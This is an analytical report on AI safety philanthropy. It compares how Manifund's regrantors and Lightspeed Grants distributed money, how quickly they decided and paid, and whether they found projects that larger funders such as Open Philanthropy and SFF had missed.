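| Projects above $50,000 | 8, with 56% of the money | 53, with 91% |
| Projects from $5,000 to $50,000 | 49, with 41% | 37, with 8% |
| Projects below $5,000 | 31, with 3% | 5, with 0.1% |
| Share of the largest project | 18% | 5% |
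| Share of the eight largest | 56% | 32% |

Manifund rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars, so its column is approximate.

The median Manifund project got about a seventh as much as the median Lightspeed project, and Lightspeed spread its money more evenly. Their different procedures probably explain part of this. When several evaluators liked the same project, Lightspeed's refunds moved money to other projects, whereas Manifund's regrantors can each add to what the others have given. Lightspeed also had almost five times as much money, which let it fund projects lower on its evaluators' lists.

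### Small grants and large projects

In the 2025 cycle, Manifund's mean grant was about $13,600 and its median was about $6,500, compared with LTFF's earlier average of $37,000. Manifund's 54 smallest grants, all below $5,000, made up less than 5% of the money, while the six above $50,000 made up about a third.

Kidd and Manifund's director, Chen, made 40 of the 54 grants below $5,000. The other twelve regrantors on the dashboard made 78 grants averaging about $21,500. The programme's reputation for small, quick cheques therefore depends heavily on Kidd and Chen, neither of whom was among the ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025.

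Counting grants also makes the spending look more scattered than it was. Becker, for example, gave Lyptus Research $100,000 and $50,000 in the same month, which the dashboard counts as two grants. Eight projects received $1.11 million between them:

| Project | Work | Regrants | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365K | 5 |
| Lyptus Research | Early-stage AI safety research group in Sydney | $150K | 1 |
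| Lightcone Infrastructure | LessWrong, an events venue and other projects | $135K | 4 |
| Apart Research | Training and research programme for new AI safety researchers | $115K | 4 |
| Feature film | Drama about people gradually losing power to AI | $100K | 2 |
| AI Digest | Interactive explanations and demonstrations of AI | $97K | 4 |
| Acausal research and interventions | How AI systems should deal with agents they cannot communicate with | $80K | 3 |
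| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | Support for new writers on AI | $70K | 2 |

Without Forethought, the other seven would still account for 46% of the remaining money.

Regrantors supplied about 90% of what these eight projects raised on the website. Only Lightcone received much from other donors, who gave about $103,000 alongside the regrantors' $135,000. The website shows no money from other donors going to Forethought, the largest project.

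### Did regrantors fund early projects?

At the 2023 launch, Manifund expected to be most useful to people and organisations looking for $1,000 to $200,000. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund described regrants as a way to seed early projects with $5,000 to $50,000.

Manifund also advised its 2025 regrantors to be wary of organisations that had already raised $1 million or more. Such an organisation probably has a public record and fundraising staff, so Open Philanthropy should already know about it. As an example, Manifund said it was less excited by Hubinger's regrant to MATS than by his grants to the researchers he had mentored there, who had less money and were harder for other funders to notice.

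Individual grants in the 2025 cycle mostly fit the announcement. Of the 146 grants, 86 were between $5,000 and $50,000, and these made up 63% of the money. Whole projects fit less well, because an organisation that is no longer new can receive several grants within that range that add up to a large sum.

Four of the eight largest projects, Forethought, Lightcone, Apart and AI Digest, were already well under way. Together they received about $712,000, or 36% of the cycle's money. Perez wrote that Forethought's research had already been among the biggest influences on his own safety work. Apart asked for urgent funding to keep an existing programme running after June 2025.

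The other four, which received $400,000 in total, look more like what Manifund had in mind. Lyptus was a young research group, and the film, the fellowship and the acausal research were new or fairly new projects, but they needed more than $50,000. Nanda wrote that the blogging fellowship had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem" and gave it $60,000.

Some regrantors knew they were departing from the plan. Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, and said he had meant to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla defended their grants to Lightcone by arguing that many of the usual funders would not or could not support it. If they were right, an established organisation could be as neglected as a new one, so its age would be a poor test of whether a regrant was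 worthwhile.

Nanda asked Forethought to apply, which is the kind of initiative Manifund wants from regrantors, but his $200,000 grant was four times the top of the advertised range.

The money was no more evenly spread in 2023. Regrantors made about $1.92 million in grants that year, according to Manifund's review. More than half went to four recipients. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $400,000, in two payments of $200,000, for computing and other costs of research projects that Ethan Perez was mentoring. Apollo Research received $335,000, MATS at least $150,000 and Timaeus, a new group founded by Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, $143,000.

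Perez's students and Timaeus were early projects. Apollo was only a few months old but, according to Manifund, had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. In both years, a few large grants went to new projects and a few went to organisations that larger funders already supported, so concentration alone is weak evidence of whether regrantors found new work.

### What kinds of work Manifund funded

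The 88 projects in the 2025 cycle can be roughly sorted using their titles and short descriptions on the dashboard. Each project appears in only one group, and another reader might place some of the smaller projects differently.

| Kind of project | Projects | Money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations and software projects already running | 12 | $897K | 45% |
| Research and career support for individuals and small teams | 31 | $462K | 23% |
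| New or young organisations and local groups | 8 | $240K | 12% |
| Media and outreach | 7 | $204K | 10% |
| Training, events, advice and advocacy | 7 | $96K | 5% |
| Work outside AI safety | 16 | $74K | 4% |
| Travel | 7 | $11K | 0.5% |

Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* lists travel, career changes, independent researchers and early-stage organisations as the kinds of grants best suited to regrantors. Those categories cover just over half of the projects but only about 36% of the money.

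Travel grants are the clearest example of a need that a large foundation would find awkward to handle. Kidd made all of them, including $600 to present a poster in Tokyo and $502 to bring a researcher from China to a conference. Together they cost less than Lightspeed's median grant.

Career support was rare. Becker gave one person $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering, and another person $38,000 for general career support. Most of the research grants were for specific technical projects, such as testing whether a model behaves differently when it can detect that someone is evaluating it.

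Media projects received more money than the young organisations other than Lyptus. Gavin Leech gave $97,000 of one film's $100,000, writing that its makers could work for less than a tenth of what a film usually costs. Other regrantors funded two documentaries or video series about AI risk, a TikTok channel and a musical.

Regrantors used their freedom to fund some projects outside AI safety, including work on organ donation, forecasting tools, and a pilot study on reducing the need for sleep. They spent little on these projects overall. Most of the grants were tiny, although Abramovitch gave $20,000 to a YouTube channel about progress studies, which examines why science and living standards advance.

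Technical research dominated in 2023. Manifund's review lists $1.57 million of the year's $2.06 million under technical AI safety and $112,000 under AI governance. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 table, because Manifund allowed projects to count under more than one heading and included its other programmes. Even so, no heading other than technical AI safety came near $200,000 in 2023, whereas in 2025 the largest grants went to strategy research and the top eight included a film.

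### Why Manifund's totals differ

Manifund's dashboard shows $5.1 million given through regranting, while Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) puts the regranting budget to date at $5.2 million. The $0.1 million difference may be money that regrantors had not spent. In the 2025 cycle alone, they gave away $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget, a gap of the same size.

Manifund had announced $2.25 million for that cycle. It asks large donors to contribute 5% towards its running costs. If the $2.25 million included that contribution, about $2.14 million would have remained for grants, which matches the dashboard's budget.

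Manifund sent $2.06 million to projects in 2023, of which $1.92 million came from regrantors. Individual donors on the website gave another $95,000. The remaining $45,000 went through impact certificates, a scheme in which investors back a project and hope to win a prize if it succeeds.

The 146 grants do not include Jueyan Zhang's $1.15 million of loans and investments or most gifts from ordinary donors. That probably explains why the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* credited Manifund with $6 million in 2025, when its regrantors gave only about a third as much over a longer period.

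### What Lightspeed funded

Lightspeed's smallest awards were $1,000 each, for a project on AI and biology policy and another on interpretability tools. Its largest was $493,000 for Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, which was less than a tenth of the $5 million maximum. Five awards were below the $5,000 minimum that Habryka had set for requests, so those applicants presumably got only part of what they had asked for.

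Organisations listed for general support received $4.94 million, or 51% of the total, across 27 awards. FAR.AI got $472,577 and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, got $401,627. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's community and events, got another $405,000. That $405,000 all came in the second tranche, because Lightspeed had allocated those teams nothing under its procedure when it was planning to spend about $5 million.

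Lightspeed had offered applicants an alternative to LTFF, but it then gave LTFF $197,659 for the fund's managers to distribute.

SFF's table gives only a short label for each of the other 68 awards, often a surname and a subject, with the purpose to be announced later by Lightspeed. Judging by these labels, 28 awards worth $2.34 million, or 24% of Lightspeed's money, went to technical research by individuals and small teams. The share was almost the same in Manifund's 2025 cycle, but these Lightspeed awards averaged about $84,000, enough for a researcher to live on for a year, whereas a typical regrant would cover a few weeks or the computing costs of one experiment.

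Policy, law and campaigning received 11 of the 68 awards, worth $1.03 million. The largest of these, $404,200 for a project on AI safety litigation, was the third-largest award in the round. Three smaller awards, totalling $138,900, supported campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Training, events and outreach received $663,000. The remaining $644,000 went to projects unrelated to AI or hard to identify, including $60,000 for work on vegan nutrition and $22,500 for a project on stimulants. Habryka had said that he expected to fund several projects outside Lightspeed's main areas.

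Recipients were not always due the exact amount of their award. In the Lightspeed column of SFF's table, the first figure is the total award and the figure in brackets is the part paid in the first tranche. Orthogonal's $493,000 award consisted of $438,000 in the first tranche and $55,000 in the second. However, Orthogonal already had a speculation grant of $275,000, which replaced the second tranche, so it was due $713,000 in all.

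The same rule applied to MATS, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. Lightspeed had given them nothing in its first tranche, so their speculation grants of $885,000, $600,000 and $275,000 replaced everything Lightspeed recommended for them. Lightspeed's evaluators supported these projects, but this did not change how much money the projects got.

### Recipients in common

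Both programmes funded at least eight of the same recipients. SFF's table lists some of them only by surname and subject, so three of the matches rely on other evidence.

| Recipient | Manifund regrants | Lightspeed award | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $335K, 2023 | $277,169 | Same name |
| MATS | At least $150K, 2023 | $282,300 and $297,818 | Same programme under two names |
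| Timaeus | $143K, 2023 | $29,400 | Same name |
| Lantern Bioworks | $40K, 2023 | $72,000 | Same name |
| Holly Elmore | Part of Chen's $50K budget, 2023 | $88,900 | Surname and her campaign to pause AI |
| Joseph Bloom | $25K, 2023 | $52,000 | Surname and field of research |
| SaferAI | $100K, 2025 | $325,800 | "Campos Safer AI Project"; Siméon Campos directs SaferAI |
| Center for AI Safety | $250K, for a new publication | $16,154 | Same name |

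Bloom's identity is the least certain. Lightspeed's award was for a "Trajectory Models Study", which would suit his research, but the table doesn't give his first name.

Manifund credits SFF with a $455,000 grant to Timaeus in late 2023. That figure seems to include money from Lightspeed, since SFF's table lists $426,000 from its own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed, a total of $455,400.

The first six recipients in the table got money from both programmes' 2023 rounds. Manifund's regrantors gave them at least $690,000, over a third of the programme's regranting that year, and Lightspeed recommended about $1.1 million for them, 11% of its total. Most of Lightspeed's recipients do not appear among Manifund's best-known grants, though a full comparison of the 2023 lists might find more overlap.

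This much overlap suggests the two programmes made separate decisions about many of the same applicants. Lightspeed stopped taking applications on 6 July 2023 and Manifund launched its regranting programme within days, so people who needed funding that summer had good reason to try both.

The people involved were also connected. Richardson writes that Hubinger mentored Hoogland at MATS before funding Timaeus. Lightspeed recommended money for several organisations whose leaders or staff have held Manifund budgets, including Kidd's MATS, Gleave's FAR.AI, Hobbhahn's Apollo and Leech's Arb Research. Its recommendations for those four totalled $1.46 million, about 15% of the round.

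Some of the money came from the same source. Abramovitch funded Bloom, and Chen funded Elmore and Lantern, from budgets that came mainly from Manifund's SFF grant. These projects may therefore have received Jaan Tallinn's money twice, through two sets of decision-makers.

Those decision-makers did not always agree, though. Lightspeed gave Bloom, Timaeus and Lantern nothing in its first tranche and funded them only when more money arrived. Its evaluators may have been less impressed than Manifund's regrantors. They may also have known that Manifund had already paid for the most urgent part of the work, which would have made further funding less valuable.

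Several of Manifund's 2023 grants have no obvious counterpart in Lightspeed's list. They include the $400,000 for Perez's projects, $2,500 for Neuronpedia (then a game about interpreting neural networks) and $7,200 for five weeks of Robert Long's research on AI consciousness. Gavriel Kleinwaks, a regrantor who specialised in biosecurity, spent $41,700 of her $50,000 budget on a proposal to the UK government about detecting pathogens and disinfecting air with ultraviolet light. Becker had told her about it but could not fund it himself because of a conflict of interest.

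These are more likely to be projects that only a regrantor would have found. But SFF's table leaves out the roughly 500 requests that Lightspeed turned down, so some of the people behind these projects may have applied to Lightspeed and been rejected.

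## How fast were the decisions and payments?

Funders' speed figures are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the wait for a decision and then for payment. Lightspeed counted from application to decision. Manifund says that, when necessary, money can reach a grantee's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation, but this excludes the time a proposal waited for a regrantor to take an interest. The Future Fund's 72-hour figure was also counted from the recommendation.

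### Lightspeed's August deadline

Lightspeed took applications from 7 June to 6 July 2023 and promised most applicants an answer in 30 to 60 days. The wait depended on when they applied, because Lightspeed planned to announce these decisions together around the start of August. Applicants for venture grants were to hear within 14 days.

A reader of the Lightspeed launch post asked why anyone should believe the promised deadlines when EA organisations so often missed their own. Habryka called this "a pretty fair criticism". He was confident of meeting the August deadline because the evaluation procedure was built around it. He also expected to keep the 14-day promise, though perhaps by rejecting many applicants.

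On 29 July Lightspeed emailed the more than 200 people who had applied for both a venture grant and the main round. It told them that venture granting was over and that they would probably hear about the main round on 14 August, with money going out by the end of that month. By then, even those who had applied on the last day had waited 23 days. Habryka later recalled that everyone had learned within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant. The email seems to contradict this, unless Lightspeed had already turned these people down in an earlier message.

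It is unclear how many of the 200 got a venture grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) table shows speculation grants to six of Lightspeed's 95 recipients, including the four whose fast grants replaced part of their Lightspeed awards. All six were organisations, and they may have got the money by applying to SFF directly. The table shows none for the individuals and small projects it lists by surname or subject.

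Lightspeed sent at least one email about the main round on 8 August, to an applicant who had proposed monitoring wastewater in Nigeria. The email bounced, and Habryka discovered this only when the applicant asked months later why he hadn't heard back. If the remaining emails went out by 14 August, applicants waited 33 to 68 days, depending on when they had applied. LTFF, whose slowness had helped inspire the main round, had a median response time of 29 days in 2022 and early 2023. The main round was therefore no faster, but its applicants had the advantage of knowing when to expect an answer.

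JJ Hepburn later asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why Lightspeed had not run again. He thought its decisions had taken much longer than expected but were still fairly quick, and he praised Lightspeed for keeping applicants informed. He judges funders more by how late they are than by the total wait, because he sees uncertainty as the real problem for applicants. Habryka replied that the team had kept to its timetable or overrun it by perhaps a week or two, which the August dates support.

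Hepburn may have been thinking of the second tranche, in which Lightspeed reversed some of its rejections. SFF's table gives no dates for either tranche, but SFF used Lightspeed's amounts when deciding its own grants in the second half of 2023, so Lightspeed had presumably settled the second tranche by then.

Hepburn also found the S-process an odd choice for a fast programme, since one missing input can delay everyone's result. Habryka answered that venture and speculation grants were the fast part, and by far the fastest way of deciding grants he knew of. Most applicants, though, went through the main round. At the launch, a member of the LessWrong team had argued that the name should be reserved for money that arrives in about 24 hours, and suggested "Quite Fast Grants" instead.

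Payment could take even longer for people in some countries. Lightspeed's application form included a warning about China and India, and Habryka considered adding Russia after an applicant said that few Russian banks could still receive money from abroad.

### Can Manifund pay within days?

Chen has written that Manifund values moving money quickly "to almost a sacred level", because a grantee who gets money a month earlier can often start hiring a month earlier. His programme's speed is hard to check from the public record because Manifund's project pages round their dates. For example, Schneider's fundraising page for ChinaTalk, his publication on China and technology, dates both a $10,000 donation and the withdrawal of that sum to "about 3 years ago", so the two could have been two days or two months apart.

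The dashboard from Manifund is a little more precise, since it gives the month of every regrant in the 2025 cycle. Of the 88 projects, 25 had more than one regrantor. For 17 of these, all the regrants came in the same calendar month, including the five to Forethought in February 2026. The other eight took longer:

| Project | First regrant | Last regrant | Given in the first month | Total regranted |
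|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | June 2025 | January 2026 | $10K | $135K |
| Acausal research and interventions | June 2025 | January 2026 | $60K | $80K |
| AI Digest | June 2025 | December 2025 | $25K | $97K |
| Research on AI scams targeting older people | June 2025 | September 2025 | $4K | $15K |
| Agent Island, a test of how AI agents cooperate and compete | February 2026 | May 2026 | $2K | $5K |
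| TransformerLens | July 2025 | August 2025 | $16K | $18K |
| TikTok channel on AI safety | August 2025 | September 2025 | $10K | $11K |
| *Making God*, a documentary | April 2025 | May 2025 | $5K | $10K |

Once one regrantor has backed a project, others who want to join usually do so within weeks. A later grant doesn't necessarily mean a delay. Becker made four separate grants to AI Digest between July and December, which looks more like continuing support than a slow decision. These figures start from the first regrant, so they exclude any wait before it.

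A few grants came when the recipients needed them. Apart Research's funding was due to end in June 2025, and it got all its regrants that month. In October, Kidd paid $500 in emergency travel costs for someone to attend a conference in New York. But the next month, according to Manifund, he gave $1,300 for a poster that the grantee had already presented, so someone else had to cover the cost first.

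The dashboard also omits proposals that no regrantor funded. In 2023, these made up at least half of the 150 proposals Manifund received. Regrantors don't have to answer proposals on Manifund, whereas rejected Lightspeed applicants could expect to hear on a particular date.

Other proposals get only part of the money they ask for. According to Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), the group asked for $670,000 for four projects in a later proposal on the site and received $80,680. It covered the rest of its costs with grants from SFF, Coefficient Giving and the UK's AI Security Institute, and never attempted one of the four projects.

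### From the idea to the first money

Timaeus's first grant came much faster. Timaeus began planning its organisation in June 2023. When it posted its first proposal on Manifund, it had no other funding and had sent similar but broader requests to Lightspeed and SFF. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) dates the resulting $143,000 grant to August, about two months after planning began. Lightspeed was also announcing its decisions that month, but gave Timaeus nothing in its first tranche.

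In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson dates the regrant to "late 2023" and credits it with speeding up the research by months. The more specific date of August makes his claim easier to believe, because the SFF money and Lightspeed's second tranche came later.

Bloom waited longer. He had already been working independently for six months when Abramovitch backed him in July 2023. Abramovitch decided quickly, but the money was not available until the project reached its minimum funding in August.

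According to Becker's account, which Manifund quotes, Robert Long wanted a desk and access to AI models for his research on AI consciousness, but was unsure whether to ask even for that. Becker's grant paid for Long's time, so that he could do the research instead of applying for jobs. Regrantors who notice such hesitation can remove a delay that funders' response times don't include, because it occurs before anyone applies.

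Some applicants start work before they have funding. Manifold, Manifund's parent company, built the first version of its prediction market before it heard back about its first grant, and it recommends in its draft advice for funders that other applicants consider doing the same. This works only for people who can afford to work unpaid.

### How long other funders took

Some LTFF applicants waited much longer than the median of 29 days. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those that passed an initial screening, which implies that about a quarter of all applications were rejected at the screening. If the median includes those quick rejections, applicants who received a full evaluation typically waited more than 29 days. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) apologised to one person who had applied at the end of April and sent two emails over the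 next four months without getting a reply.

Later figures for EA Funds, the group of funds that includes LTFF, looked better. Applications from the previous 90 days had a median turnaround of 20 days and a mean of 25. For the previous 30 days, the median was 15 and the mean 14. A commenter pointed out that the 30-day figures could not include any wait longer than 30 days, and asked for figures on older applications, including the slowest 5%. The manager who had supplied the numbers agreed that a few very slow cases made the experience much worse for applicants.

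LTFF grantees could also wait for payment after their grants were approved. When Bergal and colleagues published their report, the alignment researcher Alexander Turner had not yet received the $220,000 the fund had approved for him.

SFF was slower. One year it took about five months to decide on a Manifund application for up to $1.2 million, and it granted about $90,000. Chen thought SFF had been unusually slow because it was changing its process, and estimated the usual wait at two to three months. Manifold's draft describes another SFF application for which the announcement took three months and due diligence, the legal and financial checks before payment, took two more. The S-process can't explain all of the delay, since Lightspeed also used it and began sending answers about five weeks after its deadline.

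Coefficient Giving separates the stages more clearly than the other funders. According to its *Grantmaking Process* page, a typical investigation takes one to three months, and a complex or multi-year grant usually takes four to six. Approval often takes another one to two weeks. A partner organisation then does legal checks and pays the money. The table gives the median number of days for this last stage. The 2023 figures come from an older version of the page, from when the funder was called Open Philanthropy.

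| Recipient | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 23 | 22 |
| US nonprofits | 25 | 22 |
| US universities | 52 for all universities | 50 |
| International universities | 52 for all universities | 76 |
| International nonprofits | 47 for all international recipients | 40 |

An individual researcher would therefore have waited roughly two to four months in 2024 from the start of a typical Coefficient Giving investigation to payment. The wait would have been about four or five weeks if measured from the investigator's decision to support the grant, just as Manifund measures from a regrantor's recommendation. However, Manifund's figure of less than a week is for urgent cases, while Coefficient Giving's payment times are medians.

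Open Philanthropy could sometimes investigate a small or urgent grant, or one to an organisation it knew well, in a week or less. Even then, it told applicants to one of its programmes that it generally could not pay in fewer than five business days. Chen accepted that three months was a reasonable time to decide on a grant of more than $500,000. The speed argument for regranting is strongest for much smaller grants, because the wait can be longer than the funded work itself.

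These older figures may no longer describe Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports that it has shortened its investigations and removed some of the steps that caused delays. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides its main investigator, which is closer to how a regrantor works. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. The grant is for setting up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

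In Manifund's *Find funding fast*, Chen recommends two other quick funders, BlueDot's Rapid Grants and Zhang's AISTOF. There is still little evidence that Coefficient Giving has become faster. The 2026 post includes no new median, and the speed of funding for an eminent mathematician's $10 million institute is a poor guide to how long an unknown researcher would wait for $10,000.

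## Did they find projects that large funders had missed?

A large funder can miss a project in four ways. It may never hear of the project. It may know about the project but decline to fund it, either because it doubts the work or because nobody has time for such a small grant. It may be unable to fund the project for political or legal reasons. Or it may intend to fund the project but do so later than others.

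| What happened at the large funder | Evidence that would show it | What a regrant adds |
|---|---|---|
| It never heard of the project | The funder says so, or the recipient had not approached it | The project itself, if nobody else would have found it |
| It knew and declined | A rejection, or an account of what the funder said | A second judgement, or time that the funder lacked |
| It could not pay | A restriction that the funder or the recipient describes | Money without that restriction |
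| It would have paid later | A later grant for the same work | A head start |

The best evidence would come from the large funders, but foundations rarely explain why they did not make a grant. Most of what is known comes from regrantors and grantees, who both have reasons to believe the money mattered.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) put approved grants on hold in 2023, and some applicants apparently didn't know. One commenter told LTFF about an applicant who had not heard of the hold and suspected that it had affected their own application. A regrantor who funded such a person would have helped someone whom LTFF had already found but could not afford to fund.

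### Projects that large funders had not seen

The clearest case is a survey of AI safety research. In 2024 Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 for a basic update of a popular survey he had co-written the year before, or $17,000 for a fuller one. Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000 between them. Chen mentioned the project in a forum post, and Open Philanthropy then added $5,000. In a comment on the Manifund page for *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Open Philanthropy thanked Chen for bringing the project to its attention.

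Manifund has since told donors that this led the foundation to fund "the rest" of the survey. Richardson describes a smaller contribution. Other donors gave $12,000, and Open Philanthropy decided not to fund the polished report for policymakers included in the $17,000 version. Leech didn't produce that report and kept the surplus for the 2025 edition.

The survey came out on 29 December 2024, roughly on time, and Leech wrote in his final report on Manifund that only one entry had needed notable corrections. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) warns that its authors spent only about an hour on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. It got about half as many upvotes as the first edition. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant knowing this, though Nanda, who paid for most of it, was less sure it had been especially good. The regrantors found a project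 the largest funder had not seen, but it was modest and had a successful predecessor.

Private knowledge mattered more in the case of Robert Long. In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long proposed to spend five weeks planning and doing experiments instead of giving interviews and applying for jobs and funding. Becker knew Long was hesitant about this research because they had been housemates for a couple of months in early 2023. Becker estimated that the interviews and applications would take 100 hours over the five weeks, rounded this up to 120, and paid $60 an hour, for a total of $7,200.

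Long was already known, however, having led a research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and just finished a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. Becker doubted that Long needed the money "in some sense", and thought he could change less than half of what Long did with his time. Long's Manifund account supports the doubt about need, since he withdrew $10,000 of the $12,020 that Becker and others gave him and left the rest there.

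Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". He used the time to finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether an AI system's statements about itself can be evidence of its moral status, and the paper grew into a small research programme. Becker had listed the paper among Long's existing commitments, so the grant probably sped up the paper rather than started it.

A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to Manifund. One of its funders, Longview Philanthropy, has since begun funding the field on a larger scale. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) is at least Longview's second yearly call for such work. Becker's grant to Long came before that money, but it paid for only 120 hours of work and can explain only a little of what Eleos became.

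### A game and an independent researcher

Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom are two of Manifund's favourite examples. In both cases the regrantor was right about the person, but the work he funded mattered much less than what followed.

In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, thanks Manifund for being Neuronpedia's first donor. In July 2023, Chen gave him $2,500 for a working game he had already built, in which players explained what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Chen guessed that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the market. He admired the website but had only a weak sense of whether it would help AI safety.

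Soon after Chen's $2,500 grant, Lin received $25,000 from a funder called "EV" in the comments. This was probably Effective Ventures, since Neuronpedia's launch post mentions a three-month EA grant that was about to run out. Because another funder gave ten times as much so soon, Neuronpedia would probably have survived without Chen's grant.

Lin then dropped the game and rebuilt the site for researchers who use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into concepts people can recognise. By February 2024 he had spent his grants and was paying the bills himself. LTFF later supported him. Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he had made the platform's code and four terabytes of data public. Manifund reports that DeepMind and Anthropic use the platform.

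Bloom was one of the researchers who helped Lin change direction. He had received $51,400 through Manifund to study models trained to choose actions in simple grid worlds. That total included Abramovitch's $25,000 and the matching gift from Mavrides. After four months, Bloom reported slower progress than he had expected and wrote that he could not claim to have "moved the needle" much on alignment. He asked his two main donors whether he could switch to studying sparse autoencoders, and they agreed.

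That permission was probably worth more than the original plan. Bloom wrote his own software for training sparse autoencoders, working under Nanda's supervision at MATS, and published a set of them for a small language model. Manifund credits the grant with helping him release SAE Lens, a widely used software library, and work with DeepMind on a similar collection for Google's models, though MATS also deserves some of the credit. He and Lin later worked together as Decode Research, and by 2026 he was leading work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

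Bloom was also fairly visible before the regrant. DeepMind had interviewed him for a job and turned him down, and his collaborator Jay Bailey already had funding for the same line of research. Lightspeed later gave Bloom another six months of funding. His update on Manifund confirms this, so he is the "Bloom" in SFF's table.

If Lightspeed would have funded Bloom anyway, Abramovitch's regrant got him money a few months earlier. But Lightspeed did not fund Bloom until its second tranche, so without the regrant he would have spent the autumn of 2023 not knowing whether Lightspeed would fund him.

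### Too small for a large funder

ChinaTalk is the best example of a project that a large funder knew about and liked but did not fund at the time. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, ran the newsletter and podcast part-time on about $35,000 a year, mostly from subscriptions, and supported himself by consulting. He asked Manifund for $150,000 so he could work on ChinaTalk full-time and hire a researcher. He received about $37,000 from Becker and Hubinger in 2023 and 2024.

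Becker had listened to ChinaTalk for years and did not understand why no one else was funding it. Under Manifund's *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*, he listed possible explanations that would not worry him, such as funders lacking expertise on China, and some that would, such as specialists thinking poorly of Schneider. He then called Schneider and learned that Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had been enthusiastic about the podcast but was too busy to consider grants of that size.

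Schneider had left this endorsement out of his application. Becker took this to mean that Schneider was bad at writing proposals for Manifund's audience and was not trying to manipulate him. The grant still seemed "too good to be true", so Becker consulted a China specialist who had once been mildly sceptical of Schneider's technical expertise, and a senior researcher whose judgement he trusted. Both were enthusiastic about the grant.

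Becker's account of Muehlhauser's view is second-hand, but it fits with Coefficient Giving later becoming one of ChinaTalk's funders. By that account, Open Philanthropy already knew enough about ChinaTalk but had no one with the time to make a small grant. Becker's advantage as a regrantor was therefore time, rather than the local knowledge usually cited in favor of regranting.

Politics may also have played a part. Becker thought philanthropists were nervous about China in general, and that effective altruists were especially wary of anything resembling an AI race.

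ChinaTalk has since grown, from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 by spring 2025, and now has five full-time staff. It published a translated interview with the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before the company became famous in the West. By its own account, its readers include senior officials in the White House and Congress.

The growth in subscribers is weaker evidence of the grant's effect than it looks, because Schneider's audience was growing faster before the grant than after it. His proposal reported growth of 140% in the previous year. Manifund's claim that the money let Schneider spend less time on consulting is more convincing, because the grant was about as large as ChinaTalk's yearly budget.

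A regrantor can also fund a project because they disagree with a large funder's priorities. *Why I funded PIBBSS* argues that mainstream funders of technical AI safety had moved towards applied research, leaving less money for PIBBSS, which supports more theoretical work. But SFF recommended $186,000 for the programme in the second half of 2023, so it was not entirely neglected.

### When large funders could not pay

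In February 2025 Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management and rates companies on it. Richardson listed this as one of three regrants that were poor fits for the programme. He worried that SaferAI's leaders were inexperienced for an organisation growing so quickly, and that more money would not help much if they lacked the capacity to manage new staff. He also noted that SaferAI already had several institutional and private funders.

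Gleave stood by the grant. He considered SaferAI one of very few EU policy groups to have gained any traction, and the only one he could think of in France. He added that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money, which "really limits the number of other sources".

If Gleave is right, SaferAI is one of the strongest cases for regranting in Richardson's review, because the field's largest funder was unavailable to it. Richardson's objection is about how well SaferAI could use the money, which is a separate question. His point about other funders weakens the case somewhat. Lightspeed appears to have funded SaferAI in 2023, so at least one major donor, Jaan Tallinn, was willing and able to fund it. In its final report on Manifund, SaferAI describes the regrant as general support and funding to hire two machine-learning researchers. It reports work on the EU's code of practice for AI and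 on measuring the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Campaigns for a pause in AI development had a similar problem. Some large funders avoided them, and a foundation that works with governments or AI companies has reason not to fund a campaign against those companies' main business. Lightspeed recommended $88,900 for Holly Elmore's campaign, $30,000 for a project by Colbourn and $20,000 for PauseAI. Elmore had already received about $5,300 through Manifund, according to a list of grants in Longterm Wiki's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*.

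Lightspeed allocated 86% of the campaigns' money in its first tranche, for which the S-process required only one enthusiastic evaluator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) table for the same half-year lists no SFF money for any of the three campaigns. Of Lightspeed's 95 recipients, only 13 also received money from SFF's side, including two that had only speculation grants. The other 82 account for $6.85 million, or 71% of what Lightspeed recommended.

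SFF had not necessarily missed these projects. It settled its amounts after Lightspeed's, so a zero from SFF may mean that Lightspeed had already met the need. Many of the 82 were also individuals, who may never have applied to SFF, since its own grants that round went to organisations and groups.

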